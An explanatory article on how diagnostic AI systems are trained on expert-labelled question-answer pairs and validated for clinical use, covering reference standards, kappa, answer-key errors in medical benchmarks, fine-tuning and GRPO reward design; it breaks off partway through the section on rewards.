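# Training diagnostic AI on expert answers and signing it off for clinical use

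## From expert teaching to patient care: the steps and the basic measures

A diagnostic AI system is a computer program that takes in information about a patient and returns a judgment about what is wrong. The input may be a description of symptoms, a medical record, or an image such as a photograph of the retina. The output may be a single diagnosis or a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's complaint. In screening, a referral decision is often enough. *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography*, a study by researchers in Singapore, sorted photographs of diabetic patients' eyes into those needing no referral, a non-urgent referral or an urgent one. Photographs too poor to read went into the non-urgent group.

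Most diagnostic AI is either an image classifier, which chooses one label from a fixed list for each picture, or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which reads text (and now often images too) and writes its answer in ordinary sentences. Doctors commonly teach both by example. They supply or check the right answers for many cases, and training adjusts the program until its answers come close to theirs. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), Microsoft's system MAI-DxO diagnosed more accurately than generalist physicians in a peer-reviewed study and chose tests with lower estimated costs. Those cases were simulations, though, and much work remains before a hospital can safely use such a system on its patients.

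### Two question-answer pairs

Diagnostic AI is trained on question-answer pairs. Each pair combines a case description, image or patient question with the answer an expert gave or approved. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents 14,489 pairs for language models, made from published case reports, which are articles in which doctors describe one instructive patient. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) presents 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions for image classifiers. Here is a pair of each kind, with the text pair shortened.

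| | For a language model | For an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A 47-year-old woman has no breast symptoms, but a screening mammogram shows clustered calcifications in her left breast. Her mother had breast and ovarian cancer. Ultrasound and MRI show a mass a little over a centimetre across. A needle biopsy finds ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. She chooses to have the breast removed. | A magnified photograph of one pigmented spot on the skin |
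| Answer | Sebaceous carcinoma, with reasons for rejecting two similar cancers | Melanoma, one of seven permitted labels |
| Where the answer comes from | The doctors who published the case | A pathologist's report on the tissue |

The image label drastically shortens the diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues give the example of a report that reads "superficial spreading melanoma in situ, arising in a preexisting dermal nevus", which the dataset reduces to the single word "melanoma". The text pair keeps more of the doctors' thinking, but nothing in the question favours sebaceous carcinoma, a rare tumour, and the biopsy names a different and much more common cancer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection still includes some cases that nobody could diagnose from the information given. An answer can therefore be correct and come from real doctors but still be a poor training example.

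### From written rules to learned examples

The first diagnostic programs relied on hand-written rules rather than learning from cases. Programmers interviewed doctors and entered their knowledge in the form "if these findings, then this conclusion". MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the early 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections, had about 500 such rules, according to *Introducing AI to the molecular tumor board*. The physician answered a series of questions and received a list of likely bacteria in order of probability. INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, was an attempt to capture the expertise of a single eminent internist, Jack Myers. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* explains that programs of this type faded from use because their limited rules did not cover every setting and case, updates had to be entered laboriously by hand,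 and clinicians had to retype patient data because the programs were separate from the hospital's main records. Programs that learn from examples do not need hand-written rules. Tschandl and colleagues trace this approach in their own field to 1994, when Binder and colleagues trained a neural network on a small sample to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The expert now supplies only the answer, and the program learns how to reach it. This is far less work for the expert, but nobody can check the system by reading through its rules, so checking it depends much more on testing.

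### The steps, and who answers for each

The work has eight steps, from the first training pair to routine use. Who is responsible for each step varies between countries and projects, but the division below is typical.

| Step | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs | Experts write answers or check existing ones | The experts for the answers they check, the developer for the choice of cases |
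| Training | The model learns to reproduce the answers, then to produce answers that score well | The developer |
| Examination | The system answers cases it has not met before | The developer, preferably with outside examiners |
| Pass mark | The result either reaches a level fixed in advance or falls short | The developer and its clinical advisers, subject to what a regulator demands |
| Trial | The system runs on real patients' cases | The study's investigators and the hospital |
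| Approval | An accountable person or body records that the system may be used for a stated purpose (a sign-off) | A regulator for the product, the hospital for its own wards |
| Staged release | A clinician checks every case at first, and the checking loosens as results come in | The hospital and the reviewing clinicians |
| Monitoring | Staff look for declining performance and unexpected harm | The developer and the hospital |

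Training usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, an existing model is trained on the pairs until it reproduces the given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and higher-scoring answers become more likely. The score, or reward, is harder to define for a diagnosis than for an arithmetic problem, because a medical question may have several valid answers in different words, as MBZUAI's *How reinforcement learning can help medical AI systems reason like a doctor* (2026) explains.

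Clinical testing also happens in stages, and *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that guides gallbladder surgeons, sets out a strict order for them. Developers first test a frozen version of the system on data from other places and later dates. They then run it on live cases without showing its output to the surgeon, a stage called silent deployment. Small live studies follow, to examine usability and how the system fails. Trials comparing care with and without the system come last. The evidence has to be stronger the closer an output comes to an irreversible act, so a program that tells a surgeon where to cut needs stronger evidence than one that suggests a second look at a photograph.

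This progression looks much like a doctor's training, and regulators have noticed the similarity. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. The trade publication MedTech Dive describes the paper's central idea as a "competency-based assessment" that borrows from the exams, supervision and public reporting used to evaluate physicians. The law firm WSGR summarises the sequence as benchmarking and clinical confirmation before a product reaches the market, followed by monitoring. These proposals were issued for comment and are not yet binding.

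The table makes responsibility for failures look more settled than it is. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors are pressing the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Providers have an obvious interest in that outcome, but the argument is strong for the early steps, since a hospital cannot inspect training data it has never seen. It is weaker for release, where the hospital decides which patients the system will be used for. *Critical activities for successful implementation and adoption of AI in healthcare* sets out a substantial list of duties for the adopting hospital before the system is switched on, including analyzing the problem to be solved and the likely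 effect on patients and clinical roles.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Suppose an examination includes 200 people, 100 with a disease and 100 without, and the system classifies 90 of each group correctly.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| System clears | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Here, each is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%.

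The three results match only because of how this example is built. Sensitivity comes from the left-hand column of the table and specificity from the column beside it, so neither depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. Positive predictive value is the figure that matters most to a patient who has just been flagged. It comes from the top row, which includes both groups, so it drops when few of the people tested have the disease.

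Sensitivity and specificity near 90% are realistic for some tasks. During development, the eye-screening software in *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software* detected diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer with a sensitivity of 89.2% and a specificity of 90.1%. But Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) stress in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, that both measures vary with the setting, how patients present and which tests they have already had. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) have since extended the checklist to AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

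Results from a system that names one disease out of thousands don't fit well in a two-column table, so researchers often report plain accuracy, the share of cases with the right diagnosis. Accuracy depends on how many answers the system may give. On the MedCaseReasoning cases, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 was right 47% of the time with a single answer and 64.5% of the time when any of ten answers could count. The first figure applies to a system that must commit to one diagnosis, and the second to one that offers a doctor a list to work through.

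### Where the right answers come from

All these measures depend on knowing which 100 people have the disease. The reference standard supplies the diagnosis that is treated as correct when a system is scored. Bossuyt and colleagues define it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. They reserve the term "gold standard" for a method that is free of error, which few methods are.

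A reference standard can mix several kinds of evidence, as it does for the skin photographs. For more than half of the lesions, a pathologist had examined the tissue. Some facial lesions were diagnosed with a microscope technique that works on living skin. Moles counted as benign if they had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. The remaining typical benign cases were labeled by expert opinion alone: two of the dataset's makers, both experienced dermatologists, looked at the image, and the label stood if they independently gave the same unequivocal diagnosis. Pathology also involves judgment, and Tschandl and colleagues left out lesions with reports such as "favor nevus but cannot rule out evolving melanoma in situ".

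In eye screening, the usual standard is expert opinion. In *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model*, 21 ophthalmologists graded 58,790 training photographs, and each photograph went from one grader to the next until three gradings agreed. *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases* took its 300 test photographs from the same online collection, with labels set by the same rule. When a system is trained and tested on such labels, a score of 90% measures how often it agrees with ophthalmologists, not how often they are right. If the system correctly detected something they had all missed, its score would fall.

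The reference standard can even include the system's own answers. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study within a national screening programme, retinal specialists settled the grade for many images. If they had not reviewed an image but the algorithm and the regional grader agreed on its severity, that grade became the reference. This saves specialists a great deal of time, but any mistake the two shared on these images would have counted as correct for both.

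### Three things that "expert approval" can mean

A developer who calls a system "approved by experts" may mean that experts approved a training answer, the whole system, or a decision about one patient. Each kind of approval rests on different evidence and usually comes from different experts.

A training answer counts as approved once a clinician has checked the question-answer pair and found it sound. For MedCaseReasoning, four board-certified physicians checked 100 randomly chosen cases, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each. They found 98% free of invented details, and judged that in 92% the final diagnosis was faithful to the source article and reasonable to infer from the case. The sample was about 0.7% of the collection. If the sample is typical, more than a thousand of the remaining pairs have an answer that a physician would not have approved. The physicians judged only the text, before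 any system had been trained on it.

In the table of steps, "sign-off" means approval of a whole system. It is based on examination and trial results and covers a stated purpose, such as detecting referable eye disease in adults with diabetes. The people who approve the system may never have seen a training pair. What the approval permits also depends on the type of tool. The National Academy of Medicine distinguishes assistive tools, which leave a human some part in the analysis and decision, from autonomous tools, which operate independently. It gives IDx-DR, a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, as an example of an autonomous tool.

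Even after an assistive tool is signed off, a clinician must still approve each decision. The clinician knows things that the examiners did not, such as what the patient just said, but has only one case to go on and often little time. *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and treatment of thyroid cancer* recommends that hospitals set out in writing beforehand how clinicians should resolve disagreements with the system, when to escalate an uncertain output to a human, and how to record who was responsible for the decision. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the clinician accepts the system's decision. Hospitals can measure it easily because it needs no biopsy or panel, but without those they cannot tell whether the clinician and the system were both wrong.

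## Writing the question-answer pairs and training the system to imitate them

The choice of cases for experts to answer limits what the system can learn. Cases drawn at random from hospital files keep the real mix of diseases, so common conditions make up most of the collection and rare ones hardly appear. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 random chest X-ray reports from one hospital to teach small language models to list the findings mentioned in each report. Lung lesions appeared in about 0.9% of them, or some 18 reports, which is very little to learn from, however good the labels are.

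Starting from the disease solves this problem. For *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians from Canada and China picked a disease, chose findings that go with it, and wrote a patient around them. They produced 333 practice cases with 304 different diagnoses, most of which occur only once, so rare diseases get as much space as common ones. But a system that learned only from this collection would not learn how often each disease occurs, which doctors rely on when they decide that a headache probably has no serious cause.

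Leaving out untidy cases also limits what a model can learn. Tschandl and colleagues excluded skin lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, which keeps the labels clean but means a classifier isn't trained on the lesions that pathologists find hard. Text has the same problem. If every question contains all the necessary facts and has one right answer, the training data has no examples of asking for more information or rejecting a false assumption. For Alibaba's medical model, Li, Yan and colleagues mixed anonymous questions from real users with artificial ones that deliberately included problems, such as contradictory reference material or a mistaken premise (*QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, 2025).

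### Writing answers or correcting drafts

Writing a good answer from scratch takes an expert a long time, so some developers have a language model write a draft for the expert to correct. At Alibaba, a model produced several answers to each question, an automatic scorer picked the best, and medical experts who could see the reference material and other models' answers revised it.

*Dr. Assistant* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Baidu used its physicians earlier in the process. A language model extracted symptoms, possible diseases and diagnostic evidence from clinical guidelines, and physicians corrected its output after each step. This produced 11 structured summaries covering about 60 diseases. A model then turned each summary into 1,000 question-answer pairs, writing each answer first and then a question to fit it. This saves a lot of labour, but a mistake left in one summary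 can recur in hundreds of pairs, and the pairs add no medical knowledge beyond what the summary contains.

Checking every pair at this scale is hard. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) reports that 160 physicians worked for two months on 362,130 candidate pairs with written reasoning. The project kept 311,088, each approved by at least two clinicians. If those physicians gave all the approvals, they averaged nearly 3,900 each, which left little more than five minutes per approval even if they did nothing else in working hours. The physicians who checked a sample of MedCaseReasoning spent roughly two to four times as long on each case.

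Reviewers left 81% of the SafeMed-R1 pairs unedited. The drafts may have been good, or tired reviewers may have accepted whatever was in front of them, a tendency known as automation bias. Hiding the draft is one way to find out. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, gave physicians only the patient's notes and the question, so that no earlier answer could sway them. This takes as long as writing from scratch, so it suits a sample better than a whole collection. A quicker check is to mix drafts with known errors in with the others and count how many the reviewers catch. *MedPRMBench* (2026) has suitable material in its 13,370 medical questions, whose worked reasoning contains deliberately added errors, with an average of 3.3 faulty steps out of 9.6.

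Fang and colleagues instead had clinicians write the patient's history and the scoring criteria, and used a language model to tidy the wording and format. The clinicians then watched simulated consultations and corrected whatever went wrong.

### How many experts, and how much they write

A developer who can pay for 3,000 expert readings can have 3,000 pairs read once or 1,000 pairs read by three people. For MedPRMBench, a second physician checked the first one's work in 98.6% of the review records. Extra readers matter most for the cases that will later be used for testing, because a wrong label there distorts the score directly. Wei and colleagues had human experts label only the 200 reports in their three main test sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled all 2,000 training reports, with no formal quality check.

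The developer also has to tell the experts how much to write. A bare diagnosis is quick to write and easy to score. Adding reasons takes longer, but shows the model which findings count for and against a diagnosis and lets a reviewer check whether a right answer came from a sound argument. A developer can compromise by asking for reasons on only some of the cases. Wei and colleagues tried this with 200 of their 2,000 reports, and those 200 made a large difference.

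### When experts disagree

Two experts may give different answers to the same case because one made a slip, because the case lacks a fact that both need, or because they learned different standards. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians trained in UK practice answered 319 American exam questions, and each clinician matched the official answer 50.7% to 58.8% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the first two clinicians gave the official answer. The questions may have been too hard, the official answers may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. The way the questions were selected makes wrong official answers more likely than usual, since 80% were questions that GPT-4 had got wrong according to the same answer key.

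The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that both experts label the same way. This overstates their agreement, because two people who guessed would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Suppose two dermatologists look at the same 100 lesions.

| | B says cancer | B says benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says cancer | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| A says benign | 7 | 45 | 52 |
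| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

They agree on 85 lesions. If they had handed out their labels at random, in the same proportions, both would have said "cancer" for 0.48 × 0.47 = 22.6% of the lesions and "benign" for 0.52 × 0.53 = 27.6%. Chance alone would therefore produce about 50.1% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.70

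A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The same 85% agreement can occur with a much lower kappa. Suppose the dermatologists agree on only 2 cancers and 83 benign lesions, and disagree on 15 as before. Kappa falls to about 0.13, because two people who call nearly everything benign will agree most of the time by chance. Of the 17 lesions in which at least one of them suspects cancer, they agree on only 2. Where disease is rare, as in screening, experts can have a high overall agreement rate and still rarely agree on who is ill.

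The two people who labelled Wei and colleagues' main test set reached a kappa of 0.88. They disagreed mostly because findings were uncertain or because one of them had overlooked something. Agreeing about reasoning seems harder. When two radiologists compared pairs of machine-written explanations for 50 reports, both had a preference in 29 cases, and they chose the same explanation in only 20 of those.

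### Voting and discussion

Training normally needs one answer per case, so someone has to settle disagreements between labellers. A majority vote among three people works well if their mistakes are independent. If each labeller is right 85% of the time, all three are right in 0.85³ = 61.4% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 32.5%. The majority is right about 94% of the time, which reduces the error rate from 15% to about 6%.

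But doctors who learned from the same teachers and textbooks tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose all three labellers learned the same wrong rule, and it applies to one case in ten. To be right 85% of the time overall, each must be right on 94.4% of the other cases. The majority gets 99.1% of those right but fails on every case the wrong rule covers, so its total is 89%. More than half of the gain from voting has disappeared. Adding more labellers with the same training could not lift the total above 90%.

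Copies of one language model all have the same training. Ye and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each case and accepted an answer if at least four runs agreed. This removes random slips, but not mistakes that the model makes every time. On 50 disputed cases, physicians still disagreed with about a quarter of the accepted answers. Recruiting human labellers from different hospitals and countries makes shared mistakes less likely, but it also brings in real differences of practice, such as those between Britain and the United States.

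Instead of voting, the experts can discuss a case until they all agree. An expert who has noticed the decisive detail can then point it out to the others, rather than being outvoted two to one. Wei and colleagues settled their differences by consensus, which makes sense when many of the differences are oversights. But the most senior or most confident person may prevail, and then three opinions are worth little more than one. Discussion also takes more time, and the agreed label no longer shows that the case was difficult. None of these projects tried both methods on the same cases, so we have to choose between them by reasoning rather than measured accuracy. I would collect independent votes first, discuss only the split cases, and keep the original votes on file.

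A majority vote may be the wrong rule for finding faulty pairs. *MedErrBench* (2026) had two clinicians review every item and revised it if either one reported a substantive problem. This catches more errors than requiring both to object, but it also leads to some unnecessary revisions.

### Errors in published answer keys

Developers often take pairs from public collections of exam questions instead of commissioning new ones, and the answer keys contain mistakes. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which the key lists the glossopharyngeal nerve as the nerve for chewing. The right answer, the trigeminal nerve, was among the options. *Medmarks* (2026) includes a question that refers the reader to "the summary above" when there is no summary.

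Several groups have measured how common such faults are. The best-studied collection is MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), at least three US physicians re-examined every question in MedQA's test portion. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) traced the MedQA questions that OpenAI's model o1 had apparently got wrong back to the websites they came from. Ye and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench, a test of calculating medical risk scores from patients' notes. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a collection about pregnancy care, three resident physicians checked a random sample of the answers.

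| Collection | What the group checked | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | All 1,273 test questions | 2.9% probably have a wrong answer, 3.8% lack information, 0.7% have several right answers |
| MedQA | 63 questions that o1 "failed" | 14 lack a necessary figure, 12 are ambiguous |
| MedCalc-Bench | All 1,047 test labels | At least 27% are probably wrong or impossible to compute |
| ObGynLongBench | 100 of 1,500 answers | 1 wrong, 3 uncertain |

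In the MedQA percentages, a question counts as faulty only if all three physicians on a committee said it was. Under a simple majority, the physicians would have thrown out up to 20.9% of the questions. So qualified doctors disagree on most of the doubtful questions.

Liu and colleagues give an example of an outdated MedQA question, which describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur and asks for the likely cause. The official answer is a chromosome deletion, but the description also fits maternal alcohol consumption. The original website has since added that the baby's muscles cramp when a doctor takes the blood pressure, which points to the deletion. MedQA, compiled from public websites in 2020, still has the old version. The 26 faulty questions make up at least 2% of the test. The true share could be higher because the group did not re-examine the questions that o1 got "right".

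MedCalc-Bench has far more errors, and language models did much of the original labelling. GPT-3.5 matched patients to risk scores, GPT-4 extracted the facts from their notes, and ordinary programs did the arithmetic. Ye and colleagues produced new labels, and physicians recalculated 50 of the cases where these differed most from the old ones. The physicians agreed with 20% of the old labels and 74% of the new ones. The old labels are much more accurate than 20% overall, because these were the most disputed cases. The errors made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were. They also harm training. In a reinforcement learning experiment, a model trained on the new labels beat one trained on the old labels by 13.5 points.

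Before training on any collection, a developer can have experts check 100 random pairs. That is enough to tell a collection with 1% errors from one with 27%, but not to prove that errors are very rare. If 3% of the pairs have errors, a random sample of 100 will still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

### How supervised fine-tuning works

A language model writes its answer one word at a time (strictly speaking, one word or fragment of a word). Before each word, it calculates a probability for every word that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning feeds the model a question together with the expert's answer and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that each word of that answer becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is called the loss. Guo and colleagues use the standard formula, which for one pair amounts to:

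loss = − Σ log p(next word of the expert's answer | question and the expert's earlier words)

Suppose the expert's answer is "acute aortic dissection", and the model gives these three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the loss is −log 0.09, or about 2.4. The second word contributes most of the loss, so raising its probability can reduce the loss the most. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the probability of the whole answer rises to 0.68 and the loss falls to 0.38. The training program adjusts the model slightly after each batch of pairs and usually goes through the collection several times. An image classifier commonly uses the same formula with a single term, the probability of the expert's label.

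Nothing in this formula refers to the patient's actual disease, so if the expert was wrong, the loss falls when the model becomes more likely to make the same mistake. Scattered mistakes do less harm than shared ones because they partly cancel out, as they do in a vote. Imagine 100 benign lesions that look identical to a classifier. Experts labelled 85 of them benign and, through scattered slips, 15 of them melanoma. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives benign a probability of 85%. If it then reports the most probable label, it labels all 100 lesions correctly and is more accurate than the experts. Now suppose that the lesions are melanomas and all the experts call them benign. The loss is then lowest when the classifier gives benign a probability of 100%, so it learns to repeat the experts' mistake on every lesion.

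A chatbot may repeat more of the scattered slips than the classifier does. Many chatbots choose each word at random according to its probability, so a slip that appears in 15% of the training answers can reappear in about 15% of the chatbot's answers.

The model learns the experts' habits as well as their medical knowledge. If the experts order a scan for every headache or never admit to being unsure, training makes the model more likely to write answers that do the same. It learns just as easily to leave out what the experts habitually leave out.

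### What fine-tuning changed in two experiments

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned three small models (versions of Llama, Qwen and Phi-3) on GPT-4o's labels for their 2,000 X-ray reports. They scored the results with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. On 1,000 further reports, F1 rose from 0.445 to 0.809 for Llama, from 0.433 to 0.640 for Qwen and from 0.409 to 0.608 for Phi-3. GPT-4o had also labelled these reports, so the gains partly measure how well the small models imitate GPT-4o. Fine-tuning also improved all three models on all three test sets with human labels, which is more convincing evidence.

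The fine-tuned models did better overall but worse on some diagnoses. On the main test set, the original Llama found three of the five pneumonia cases, and the fine-tuned version found one. Qwen found four before fine-tuning and one after. Five cases are too few to prove much, but pneumonia is too serious for a drop in detection to go unnoticed in an average.

The change in reasoning was larger. Wei and colleagues measured the share of the true findings that each model mentioned in its written reasoning. After fine-tuning, Llama only listed diseases, so its share fell from 17% to zero on the main test set and also fell to zero on the other two. Qwen and Phi-3 improved on this measure on all three sets, although their reasoning sometimes supported a smaller share of their own diagnoses than before. Fine-tuning on bare labels can therefore eliminate a model's explanations, though it does not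 always do so.

Wei and colleagues attribute Llama's collapse to "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of an old ability during new training. I think imitation explains it at least as well. Every training answer had an empty reasoning section, so Llama learned to leave that section empty. The ability had probably survived, since reinforcement learning later restored much of it with only one worked example of reasoning, included in the instructions. A second round of fine-tuning, on the 200 reports for which GPT-4o had also supplied reasons, raised Llama's figure to 76%.

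Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for modest hardware, to do a harder job. It had to question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. They tested it on 50 cases it had not seen, and it passed each one only if it met every requirement the clinicians had set for that case.

| | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 26% | 39% |
| Required questions asked | 39.7% | 77.5% |
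| Cases with all required tests and other actions | 3% | 33% |
| Full passes | 0% | 8% |

The gain in full passes has a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 15 percentage points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Diagnosis improved less than questioning and testing did, as one would expect from imitation. Much of the routine of a consultation is the same from one patient to the next, so the model could copy good questions, but 42 of the 50 test cases had a diagnosis that never appeared in the training cases.

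The small model was trained on 1,235 transcripts in which larger models had met all the clinicians' requirements, rather than on conversations with doctors. The clinicians' standards therefore shaped its training indirectly, by determining which transcripts were kept. This method is inexpensive, but it leaves out the cases that no larger model handled successfully. These made up 96 of the 283 training cases, about a third, and were presumably the hardest.

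### Fine-tuning or written instructions

A developer can also add the clinicians' feedback to the model's instructions, the text it receives before every case, without changing the model's weights. Suppose a reviewer notices that the system often fails to ask women with abdominal pain whether they might be pregnant. The team can add a sentence to the instructions and test the system again, without having to collect corrected examples and retrain the model as fine-tuning requires. Anyone can read the sentence, much as doctors could inspect the knowledge in old rule-based programs line by line, and delete it if it does harm. The sentence also still works, at least roughly, when the developer switches to a newer model.

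Instructions can also divide the model's work into steps. *Teaching Large Language Models to Think Like Clinicians*, a researcher's account of one such project, describes a model that first sorts a patient's notes into standard sections, then reasons in turn as a junior doctor, a senior doctor and a head doctor. It reports better diagnoses and more trust from clinicians but gives no figures, and the project did not test corrections from clinicians.

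Instructing a model works only if it already knows the medicine and reliably does as it is told. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.826 on the main test set without further training. Llama scored 0.225 with instructions and a worked example, and needed both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to reach 0.826. Instructions become more attractive as general models get stronger, and AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, has been used in a clinic without medical fine-tuning.

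Earlier medical training does not guarantee a better starting point. Wei and colleagues also tried MedAlpaca, a model already fine-tuned on medical questions. It followed instructions so badly that it scored 0.033 before further training, and afterwards it did no better than the general models. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on medical exam questions, including two versions of MedGemma, Google's specialised medical model. With multiple-choice options, the larger MedGemma beat two general models many times its size. When the models had to answer in words without options, they all did worse, and the two MedGemmas lost the most. Their medical training seems to have helped them recognise a right answer more than produce one, which they would have to do with real patients.

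Fine-tuning makes the most sense for a hospital that cannot send patient data outside. It may have to run a small model on its own computers, and small models gain the most from training. Keeping the weights in-house also keeps the model fixed. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that companies update their hosted models without notice, so instructions that worked in testing may later run on a different model. Fine-tuning can also teach from thousands of examples, far more than anyone could turn into readable rules, and it suits habits that are easier to show than to describe, such as how to question a patient.

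A team that can use a strong general model should therefore start by giving it instructions, and fine-tune it only if the same errors persist. A team that needs a small local model will probably have to fine-tune, and should include reasons in at least some of the answers. In both cases, fixing one error can cause another, so the team should test the system again after even a one-sentence edit to the instructions.

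## Reinforcement learning from expert judgments

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning can only teach it to reproduce answers that somebody has already written. This lets training reward a good answer even if no expert would have worded it that way, and the model also learns what to avoid from its bad answers.

Imitation and reinforcement learning can have opposite effects on the same cases. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on questions about hospital patients. Imitating short reference answers cut the model's score from 75.3% to 52.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 78.0%. The scoring favoured complete plans, so the model that had learned to be brief lost points.

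The drawback is the number of answers that need a score. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 5,166 questions. The model answered each question eight times in each of three passes, producing about 124,000 answers. A physician who spent one minute on each would need more than 2,000 hours, and the next training run would need new scores. Experts therefore almost never score the answers themselves. Instead, developers use the experts' judgment to build an automatic scorer, and many of the problems in this stage arise at that step.

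### How the scores change the model

The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same case several times, and training compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score of the answer − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four answers to one case score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation is √((0.4² + 0² + 0² + 0.4²) / 4) ≈ 0.28.

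| Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.41 |

Training then makes every word of the first answer more probable and every word of the last one less probable. The two middle answers have no effect. Projects calculate advantages differently. Zhu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four and gives advantages of ±1.22. Fang and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, so their advantages would be ±0.4.

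A limit keeps each update small. For each word, training maximises the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × advantage, and (ratio held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε) × advantage

The ratio is the word's new probability divided by its old one. If ε is 0.2 and a word in a good answer had a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.60 brings no further benefit in that update. Many projects also penalize the model for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

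The formula gives every word of an answer the same advantage. If the best of the four answers contains the right diagnosis and three paragraphs of unnecessary advice, training makes the model more likely to produce both. The model can learn to keep the diagnosis and drop the advice only through comparison with other answers over many cases, and only if the score distinguishes useful advice from padding.

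If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case. This happens when a case is too hard for any attempt to succeed or has become too easy. In the run by Zhu and colleagues, tied groups rose from 2.8% in the first pass to 7.7% in the third, and by then 85% of the ties were at the maximum score. A language model compared the tied answers in pairs, and its verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. This produced a usable preference in 90 of the 847 tied groups.

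Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem when scores are close. Answers scoring 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 get the same advantages as the four in the table, although the differences may be only noise in the scoring. Setting a minimum for the divisor prevents this. With the minimum of 0.125 that one of the projects below uses, the advantages shrink to ±0.08.

### Four sources of the score

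| Source | What the developer must pay for | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's diagnosis | One label per case | How the system reached the diagnosis, and mistakes in the label |
| Reward model | Expert comparisons or criteria, and a second model to learn from them | Medical errors in well-written answers |
| Rubric | A list of criteria for every case | Anything not on the list, and which item matters most |
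| Simulated consultation | A simulated patient and test results for every case | How real patients behave, and the cost and harm of tests |

### Matching the expert's diagnosis

The cheapest reward reuses the labels from fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues continued training their three small models on the same 2,000 X-ray reports, with this reward:

reward = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × format

Accuracy here is the average of two figures for each report: the share of the model's findings that were on GPT-4o's list, and the share of GPT-4o's list that the model found. The format part was zero if the model left its reasoning section empty or just repeated its list of findings there.

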